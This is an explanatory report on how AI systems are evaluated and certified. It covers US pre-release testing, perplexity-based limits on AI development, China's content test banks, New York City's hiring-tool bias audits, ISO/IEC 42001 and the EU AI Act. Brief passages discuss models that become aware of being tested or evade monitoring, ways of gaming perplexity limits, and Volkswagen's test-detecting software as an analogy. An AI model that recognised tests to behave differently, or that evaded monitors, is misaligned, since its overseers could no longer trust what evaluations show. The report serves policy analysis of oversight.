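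People can easily cite an evaluation that failed to find harm without saying when it was done. In 2023, the research organisation RAND found that help from language models did not make plans for biological attacks more viable than plans made with the internet alone. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) cites the study to show the limits of red-teaming, but its main text attributes the result to "LLM assistance" in general and gives the date only in a footnote. Someone who copied that sentence into a briefing in 2026 would be presenting a result about models available in 2023 as reassurance about current ones.

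Sometimes a system has no bad results because nobody has tested it, or nobody was allowed to. METR skips some models or measures them late because it lacks capacity, so a model's absence from its chart tells readers nothing about the model's risk. Ho and colleagues describe a leading law school that was about to license a new AI platform when it found that the contract prohibited any "test or review". The school had the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. If the restriction had stayed, the school would have had no faults to report, however badly the platform worked.

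### What US testing before release means

In 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, announced agreements to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. *US to assess new AI models before their release*, an AFP report in The Star, calls this a policy shift. It also quotes officials as saying that the agreements build on Biden-era agreements that the Trump administration renegotiated. President Trump had rescinded a 2023 order that required developers to share safety test results with the government.

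CAISI said it would conduct evaluations and "targeted research" to assess what the models can do and improve AI security. Its director, Chris Fall, spoke of measurement science and national security. As AFP reported it, the announcement did not set a pass mark or give CAISI the power to stop a release. On that account, CAISI would produce a test report, but no certification decision would follow.

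People could easily mistake the testing for approval. The day before the announcement, the New York Times reported that the White House was discussing a working group on possible review procedures for new models. AFP, which covered the announcement, could not establish whether the two were connected, and a customer who later hears that the government tested a model is unlikely to know either.

Anthropic's Mythos model is a clearer example of the difference between testing and approval. AFP reported that the model's ability to find security vulnerabilities was the immediate reason for the policy shift. American news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was testing Mythos when Anthropic had declined to release it to the public. Since Anthropic was not planning a release, the agency's testing could hardly have been part of approving one.

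Undefined terms make this problem worse. Seven AI companies promised the Biden administration they would "red team" their models, but Ho and colleagues point out that the commitments did not define the term. A company could keep the promise with a week of serious attacks or an afternoon of casual ones, and could make the same public statement in either case.

### A proposal to limit AI by perplexity

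On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* tying limits on AI development to perplexity, together with other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose that a text has four tokens, and that the model gave the tokens that actually came probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Multiplied together, these make 0.01. The log-perplexity, which researchers also call loss, is the average surprise per token:

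−ln(0.01) / 4 ≈ 1.15

The perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A better model might have given the same tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. Its log-perplexity would be 0.58 and its perplexity 1.8.

The log-perplexity figures in the table are OpenAI's, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other two columns are calculated from them, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

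| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mainly come from better prediction, so perplexity could serve as a shared measure of general intelligence. He does not know which abilities will appear at the lowest perplexities, and he expects models at that level to be harder to audit and more aware of being tested. He therefore argues that developers should agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current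 method of monitoring models' written reasoning.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes them in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

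Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and misses the later stage of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a regulator who limited models by loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it scored 137 and o3 scored 149.

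Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. His third is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

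Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any test that includes such a token, yet it could still be extremely capable. Anyone would notice that trick, but subtler ones probably exist. Larsen and colleagues would rely on technical auditors who read the training methods and data, and who train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. They note that Pachocki does not specify who would judge compliance.

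Comparing companies requires another correction. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If another model split the four-token text above into six tokens with the same total surprise, its log-perplexity would be 0.77 instead of 1.15. An uncorrected limit would therefore bind Anthropic sooner than OpenAI. People at OpenAI answered that the adjustment is not hard. Measuring surprise per character instead of per token would remove this difference.

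Lower perplexity does not guarantee more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a less accurate model can have lower perplexity if it is more confident. Suppose two models answer ten questions with two options each. One gives the right option a probability of 0.6 every time, so it gets all ten right with a log-perplexity of 0.51. The other gives the right option 0.99 on nine questions and 0.4 on the last, so it gets one wrong but has a log-perplexity of only 0.10.

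Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of these models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading closed models behave the same way, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of AI progress. Ivanov is unsure whether they do, especially if companies put all their effort into methods the limit doesn't restrict.

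Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as part of a wider set of limits. They worry that developers would keep discovering better training methods without using them, which could lead to a sudden jump if someone stole the methods or broke the agreement.

The two chief scientists disagree less than the coverage suggests. Pachocki named advances outside pretraining as a challenge, and Kaplan would keep loss as one measure alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The headline of Lorica (2026), *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, opposes an idea neither of them proposed, though Pachocki did write of a first limit set by "some key metric".

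The proposal also changed as OpenAI's leaders took it up. Eight days after Pachocki's post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how smart superintelligence gets (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A legislator cannot tell from a log-perplexity of 0.7 how a model compares with people. The score would have to be matched to abilities through other tests, which have their own weaknesses.

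### Uses that the evidence supports

Perplexity is more useful as an early warning than as a legal limit. Kaplan writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a government could learn of a large improvement before the developer has finished the model. It could then prepare tests and ask for more information. A false warning would lead to some unnecessary work.

The same reasoning supports using a score to trigger a closer review. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify dangerous capabilities in advance and tie test results to decisions about development or release. A regulator that wanted to examine any model that might have a 24-hour horizon could allow for uncertainty by acting when the upper end of the confidence interval passed 24 hours. Opus 4.6, with an upper end of 66 hours, would have qualified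 for review, although METR's central estimate was half the threshold.

Results can be compared over time if the method stays the same. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes regular figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures. Even results from a single company can stop being comparable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI's loss curve may not correct for a change in how its models split text, made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI also admits that the curve is based on a small amount of test data.

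Manheim adds that somebody must know what to do with the result. A government that has not decided how it would respond to a high score gains little from running the evaluation.

### Evaluation as a continuing legal duty

Ho and colleagues argue that US law already supplies much of what is missing. The Government Performance and Results Act and the Evidence Act require federal agencies to measure their performance and use evidence in policymaking, and procurement law lets them check what they buy. Applying these duties to AI would shift attention from a model's benchmark score to whether a system works in a particular office, for whom and at what cost.

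The White House budget office has moved in this direction under both recent administrations. Its 2025 memo on high-impact AI kept the 2024 memo's main requirements. Agencies must test a system under realistic conditions before using it, write an impact assessment, have an independent reviewer within the agency check it, and monitor the system afterwards. A separate memo on procurement calls for quality-assurance plans with measurable outcomes. An agency has to preserve its ability to test, so it could hardly sign the contract that the law school was offered.

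Ho and colleagues want agencies to match the evaluation method to the risk, using pilots, randomised trials and continuing quality checks. This would catch several errors officials make when they rely on a published score. Officials would not treat a benchmark lead as proof that a system helps benefit claimants, or a good result before launch as sufficient if performance later declined.

It is less certain that agencies can do this work. They reported 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, more than twice as many as the year before, and had labelled over 10% of them as affecting people's rights or safety. In a 2025 survey of federal agencies, 41% were running small pilots but only 8% were seeing results from mature programmes. Ho and colleagues identify independence and resources as the central problems, and a reviewer employed by the agency that wants to use the system is not fully independent. The duties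 apply to agencies as buyers and users of AI, so a developer can still release the same model to everyone else.

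## Tests written into law in China and New York City

China and New York City have gone further than US federal agencies by requiring private companies to run particular tests. In China, providers of public generative AI services must test them against set pass rates and submit the results when they register the service. In New York City, employers that use software to screen job applicants must publish a ratio showing how different groups fare. The city sets no pass mark, but unlike China, it requires an independent tester.

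### China's question banks and pass rates

In July 2023, seven Chinese government bodies issued interim rules on generative AI, and Article 17 calls for a security assessment. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, supplied the details in February 2024 in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, describes the document as a clear standard for that assessment.

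The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), better known as GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as recommended rather than mandatory, so the duty to carry out an assessment comes from the interim rules. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the drafters, so some of the companies subject to the test helped write it.

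Both documents list the same 31 risks, in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as privacy;
- two kinds of failure in sensitive services such as medical information, namely grossly inaccurate content and content too unreliable to help the user.

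The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions and updates them at least once a month. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the provider decides how to distribute the remaining 870.

Two more banks, each with at least 500 questions, test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. The second bank stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses every question on a sensitive subject.

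The assessor then draws random samples. The table gives the minimum sample sizes and pass rates in the 2025 standard, which are almost the same as in 2024.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
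| Answers to the main question bank | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

An acceptable answer contains none of the 31 risks. Providers must also reject any training data source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy".

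Under the 2024 document, a provider can run the assessment itself or hire a third party. An in-house report needs the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. The provider submits the report when it files the service with the authorities. If it builds the service on another company's model, it must choose one already on file.

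The report gives a result for each requirement and an overall conclusion that the service meets the requirements fully, partially or not at all. A provider that does not meet a requirement can argue that another measure works equally well, or explain how it plans to comply later. TC260 does not specify which conclusion is good enough for registration, so the authorities have discretion.

Some of the numbers are also not strictly binding. In 2024 the sizes of the question banks were recommendations, which could not affect the overall conclusion. The main text of the 2025 standard includes only two of the pass rates, the 90% for answers and the 5% limit for data sources. The others are in an appendix "for reference".

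### What a pass in China shows

The sample is large enough to enforce the 90% rate. A model that answers only 88% of its question bank acceptably has at most about a 3% chance of reaching 900 out of 1,000.

The weakness is that a single rate covers all 31 risks. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on promoting terrorism or extremism. A sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of those. A model that gave unacceptable answers to all 25, and to no others, would score 97.5%.

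The refusal test might not catch this model either. If 20 of the 500 questions in that bank concern terrorism, a sample of 300 will contain about 12. A model that answered those 12 and refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 96% and still pass. By contrast, a kettle that shocks its user fails its safety test, however well it does on everything else.

Each provider writes its own questions, so scores of 93% for one service and 95% for another do not show which is safer. GB/T 45654 also suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve their models and then test again. It does not require them to keep training questions out of the final assessment, so a model may pass partly because it was trained on the same material.

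However, the 90% rate applies to the model's output before any filtering, and a provider's filters may block some of the unacceptable answers before users see them.

The test leaves out most of the dangers that evaluators such as METR and Apollo study. The 2024 document tells providers to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But the list of 31 risks does not name these dangers, so providers do not have to write any questions about them. The 2025 standard drops the passage. Both documents concern content for the public, so the question banks test neither an AI agent's use of its tools nor models that a company uses only internally.

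A pass therefore shows that a model mostly avoids forbidden content on questions its provider chose. Even this limited assurance may depend on enforcement. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published both documents in English, finds it unclear how enforceable the 2025 standard's stricter measures are, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

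### New York's impact ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" within the past year and a summary is on the employer's website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The detailed rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

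The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The rules do not require the auditor to have a licence or any particular qualification.

The main calculation has two steps:

selection rate = number selected / number of applicants

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

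If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

A ratio of 0.75 is below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold, a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment practice for spotting possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The employer can keep using the tool as long as it publishes the ratio, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer that publishes nothing can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

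In small groups, one person can move the ratio across the 0.8 line. In the city's own worked example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, or 41.2%. White men have the highest selection rate, 52.2%, so the women's ratio is 0.789. Selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.90, and selecting one fewer would lower it to 0.68. For the 164 Black women in the same example, one more selection would raise the ratio only from 0.876 to 0.888. Selecting 7 of 17 is compatible with an underlying selection rate between about 22% and 64%, so a ratio of 0.789 is very weak evidence for or against bias.

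New York City lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the worked example, an auditor could drop three of the 14 combined groups, two of them Native American or Alaska Native and the third Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women. This avoids publishing unreliable ratios but leaves the smallest minorities without any figures.

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers often use a stricter cut-off, so a correct published figure can miss the disparity that matters to applicants. Suppose that 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a published ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, 14 men and six women, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.43.

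### Who complied

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for the published audits a few months after enforcement began. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 with an audit report and 13 with a notice to candidates, including 11 with both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit.

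The other employers did not necessarily break the law. It applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies can therefore use the same software and only one of them may need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies. An employer without a published audit may have no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may be hiding a bad result. The public cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

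Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers also had a reason to keep bad results private, because a low published ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination. Auditors in a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

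In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected 116 audits from 44 reports published up to November 2024. They found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is consistent with the earlier count, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and is included in the 53% if even one of them is below 0.8.

The audits were often weak. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. One auditor used a random-number function to generate applicants' scores, which can show nothing about how the tool treats people. Other reports pooled data from several employers, as the rules allow, so readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that posted the report.

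In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 applicants from one group and half of the most selected group, for a ratio of 0.90. If another 50 applicants of unknown background all belonged to the first group and none were selected, its selection rate would fall to 30% and its ratio to 0.60. If all 50 were selected, the ratio would rise to 1.27. Under the extreme assumption that all unknown applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues examined could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share would be 28%.

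Some auditors and vendors made broad claims. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. The law sets no standard for a tool to pass, but a job seeker who reads "passed" could easily mistake the report for a certificate.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had interviewed officials, made test calls and rechecked DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer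 the complaint was about.

DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies had published audits, so the comparison does not cover employers that published none.

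DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations before anyone complains. That leaves the main gap open, because applicants seldom know that a tool has screened them unless the employer tells them. Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI Consulting, expect stricter enforcement. The firm sells these audits, so it gains if employers expect the same.

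To reduce employers' discretion, Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, even if the exact level is arbitrary. Illinois has instead prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, and required notice when AI is used, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). This ban is harder to satisfy with paperwork, but someone still has to prove discrimination in each case.

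### The cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests even though the tests had a fixed procedure and a pass mark, and a regulator had to approve the cars. Laboratories measured exhaust gases while a car followed a set pattern of speeds on rollers. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, then switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

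Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen offered technical excuses for more than a year and admitted the deception only when US regulators threatened not to approve its models for the following year.

Regulators then made testing less predictable. The EPA told manufacturers it would add tests under normal driving conditions but did not say what they would be. The European Union had already been preparing a road test, which became compulsory for new models in September 2017, alongside a revised laboratory test. Since September 2020, the European Commission has been able to check cars already on the market, order recalls and impose fines of up to €30,000 per car.

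It is harder to check how a language model behaves in ordinary use if the model can recognise tests, because the check must also look like ordinary use.

### What a fixed test gains and loses

A fixed test takes few resources to run. Anyone with the data can calculate an impact ratio in a spreadsheet, and a small team can read 1,000 answers in days. Embedded evaluators, by contrast, need months and access to a company's secrets.

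The second advantage is legal certainty, and China's test provides more of it than New York City's. A provider in China knows it needs at least 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000. A New York employer knows what to calculate, but not whether publishing a ratio of 0.78 will bring a lawsuit. However, the more certain the threshold, the more a company gains by working on its score instead of the underlying problem.

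Test results are hard to compare when the rules fix only the formula. New York's common formula let Gerchick and colleagues combine 116 audits in one dataset, but differences in data and method limited what they could compare. More than half of the audits contained ratios above 1, which should be impossible when each group is compared with the most selected one. China has fixed the risks and the pass rates but not the questions. Using the same questions for everyone would make scores comparable, but providers could then train their models on those questions.

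A fixed test covers only the subjects its drafters included. New York's audit does not cover age or disability, and China's test does not cover autonomous action. A legislature or standards committee can add such subjects, but China took 14 months to turn the technical document into a national standard, and the list of 31 risks did not change.

Each law also lacks something the other has. In China, an authority receives the result and can compare it with a threshold, but the provider may run the test itself and neither document requires it to publish the report. In New York, an outsider does the calculation and the public can read the result, but no one has to approve the tool.

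Europe kept its standard laboratory test for cars so that results could be compared, and added a less predictable test to catch cheating. Similarly, Chinese authorities could add questions that providers have not seen, and New York could recalculate ratios from an employer's records. Either change would need officials with the time and skill to run the tests, and DCWP missed most of the problems in audits that were already public.

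## What existing AI certificates attest

The Chinese and New York laws each require a particular test. Most certificates available to AI companies cover how the company is run, and only a few involve testing a product. The table compares these certificates with the EU's legal procedures, some of which do not apply yet.

| Scheme | What it covers | Criteria | Who decides | How long it lasts | What a buyer may not infer |
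|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An organisation's AI management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | Three years, with annual checks | That any particular model is safe |
| EU declaration of conformity | One high-risk AI system | The AI Act's requirements | The provider itself | Until a substantial change | That an outsider has checked the system |
| EU notified-body certificate | One high-risk AI system | The AI Act's requirements | An outside body designated by a member state | At most four or five years | That it covers later versions |
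| EU Code of Practice | A developer's handling of severe risks from its models | The Code's commitments | Nobody certifies; the European Commission supervises | No certificate | That a regulator has approved the model |
| SOC 2 report | A service company's controls over its information systems | The accounting profession's Trust Services Criteria | A licensed accountant | One date or a past period | That the company's AI behaves well |
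| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent chosen by the vendor | The scheme owner's own controls | The scheme owner, after an outside audit | Annual audit, quarterly retests | That the vendor's other agents would pass |

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certifiers

ISO/IEC (2025) define an AI management system as the parts of an organisation that set policies and objectives for AI, and the processes for achieving them. ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for such management systems, requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex adds 38 controls on subjects such as data quality and testing. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission.

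The standard requires a company to have suitable processes and follow them, but it does not set performance levels for AI systems. For example, a developer must decide how to test a system and which results are good enough for release. The auditor checks that the developer made these decisions, acted on them and kept records. The standard has no minimum score that would rule out a company requiring 80% correct answers, even if another company requires 99%.

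Organisations that provide, develop or use AI can all be certified, so a bank that rents a chatbot can hold the same kind of certificate as the chatbot's developer. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, an organisation first works out which of these roles it has. The certifier then audits the management system in two stages, first reviewing its documents and design and then examining whether it works in practice. The certificate is valid for three years, provided the organisation passes annual surveillance audits.

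A frontier developer may replace its models several times in three years. The certificate stays valid because it covers how the company works, which may change little from one model to the next.

Until July 2025, certifiers had no AI-specific standard to follow, only the general rules for certifying management systems in ISO/IEC 17021. ISO/IEC 42006 now adds requirements on conflicts of interest, staff competence, audit time and surveillance. *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), published by the British standards body BSI, explains that a new certification market needs specific criteria for the competence of certifiers' staff. Accreditation bodies can use the standard to decide which certifiers to recognise. Nearly half of its 31 pages cover how long an audit should take, with worked examples, which should make it harder for certifiers to compete by offering shorter audits.

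ISO (2025) advertises the standard as ensuring that certifiers have the necessary competence and rigour, but the standard states only that its requirements "support the demonstration of competence, consistency and reliability".

ISO/IEC 42006 also describes how a management-system certificate can contribute to a product certificate. A product certifier working under ISO/IEC 17065 can use the management-system certificate to avoid repeating work. But the product still needs a scheme with its own requirements, and a mark on the product falls under separate rules. An AI company therefore can't use its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a safety mark for a model.

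### Which frontier developers hold the certificate

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Schellman, an American firm that also audits for AIUC-1, issued the certificate. Anthropic described it as independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and reducing the risks of its AI systems. The description is fair because it refers to the framework, not to how Claude behaves.

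Large cloud companies tend to obtain certificates for particular services. In November 2024 Amazon Web Services listed four such services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers, and Textract, which extracts text from scanned documents. Google and Microsoft hold certificates that cover the AI assistants in their office software. A customer therefore has to check whether a certificate's scope includes the service it is buying. The Bedrock certificate covers how Amazon manages the service, not each model that other companies supply through it.

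Anthropic's certificate predates both ISO/IEC 42006 and Claude Opus 4. Later surveillance audits may have covered the company's work on newer models, but they would not have tested the models themselves.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates particular systems as well as the companies behind them. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control, or is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security before putting it on the market.

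For most of the listed purposes, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the AI Act, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. A vendor of recruitment software therefore judges for itself whether it has met the EU's requirements. New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, requires an outside auditor for such software but sets no standard for passing.

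Providers can also conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but they must document their reasons. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people. As in New York, a missing declaration may mean either that the rules don't apply or that the provider has interpreted them in its own favor.

The Act's outside assessors are called notified bodies. These are conformity-assessment organisations, often commercial companies, that a member state has judged competent and reported to the Commission. If a medical device already needs outside review, that review also covers its AI. Among the listed purposes, only biometric systems can require a notified body, and only if the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. For some public authorities, such as the police, a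 market surveillance authority does the assessment instead.

A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation of the AI system. It can ask for the training and test data, demand more tests, and run its own if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can access the trained model, including its parameters. The certificate lasts up to four years for the listed purposes and up to five for regulated products. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the start do not count as substantial, even if the system keeps learning in use.

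Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Without such standards, providers have to work out for themselves what "an appropriate level of accuracy" means for a recruitment tool, and makers of biometric systems may lose the option of assessing their own systems.

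The standards have come late. The first draft to reach public consultation was prEN 18286, on quality management, in October 2025. It is a separate standard from ISO/IEC 42001, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give its holder the legal presumption.

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the standards weren't ready. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to move the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On that timetable, a company buying recruitment software in December 2026 cannot expect a declaration of conformity under the AI Act for another year. A product that contains AI may already carry a CE marking under other EU laws, such as those on machinery or medical devices.

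### General-purpose models and external evaluators

The AI Act has no certificate for general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude. It relies on developers to evaluate their own models, under the supervision of the Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, though the Commission can also designate models below that level. The developer of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must also reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026.

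The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined that year. Developers who do not follow the Code must show the Commission that they comply in some other way. Signatories commit to having qualified independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators must have expertise in that risk and experience of testing models, protect the information they receive, and agree to keep commercial secrets.

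A signatory can do without external evaluators in two cases:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model with respect to that risk.
- The signatory cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception avoids repeating expensive tests on a small variation of an existing model. Among other conditions, the new model must not outscore the reference model by more than a negligible margin on relevant lightweight benchmarks. A harness that fails to bring out a new ability could therefore make a model look eligible for the exception.

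The second exception depends on a market with few evaluators. It protects small developers from having to stop work because every evaluator is busy. But it also makes the models with the most specialised risks the most likely to go without an outside test, because the fewest people are qualified to test them.

The developer sends the AI Office a report on the model, including any available reports from external evaluators. If the developer used no external evaluators, it must explain which exception applies. The AI Office can question the report, and it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. A customer who knows only that a developer has signed the Code cannot tell whether outsiders tested a particular model, what they found, or whether the AI Office agreed with the developer's conclusions.

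### SOC 2 examinations and AIUC-1

American software buyers have long asked their suppliers for SOC 2 reports. The criteria for these reports come from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for accountants. Umesh (2026) explains in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that licensed independent accountants use them to assess an organisation's controls over its information systems. Every examination covers security, and the organisation can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

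A SOC 2 examination produces an accountant's opinion and not, strictly speaking, a certificate. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. It lists the tests and any exceptions found, so a reader can learn more from it than from a badge.

A SOC 2 report can show, for example, that a company removed former employees' access to customer data, but it does not normally show whether the company's AI agent will give the same data to a stranger who asks in the right way. The AICPA has proposed an update of the SOC 2 criteria, which is open for comment until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

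AIUC-1 is meant to cover such risks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security specialist Zeltser, describes a scheme with more than 50 controls in six areas, ranging from security to effects on society. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits.

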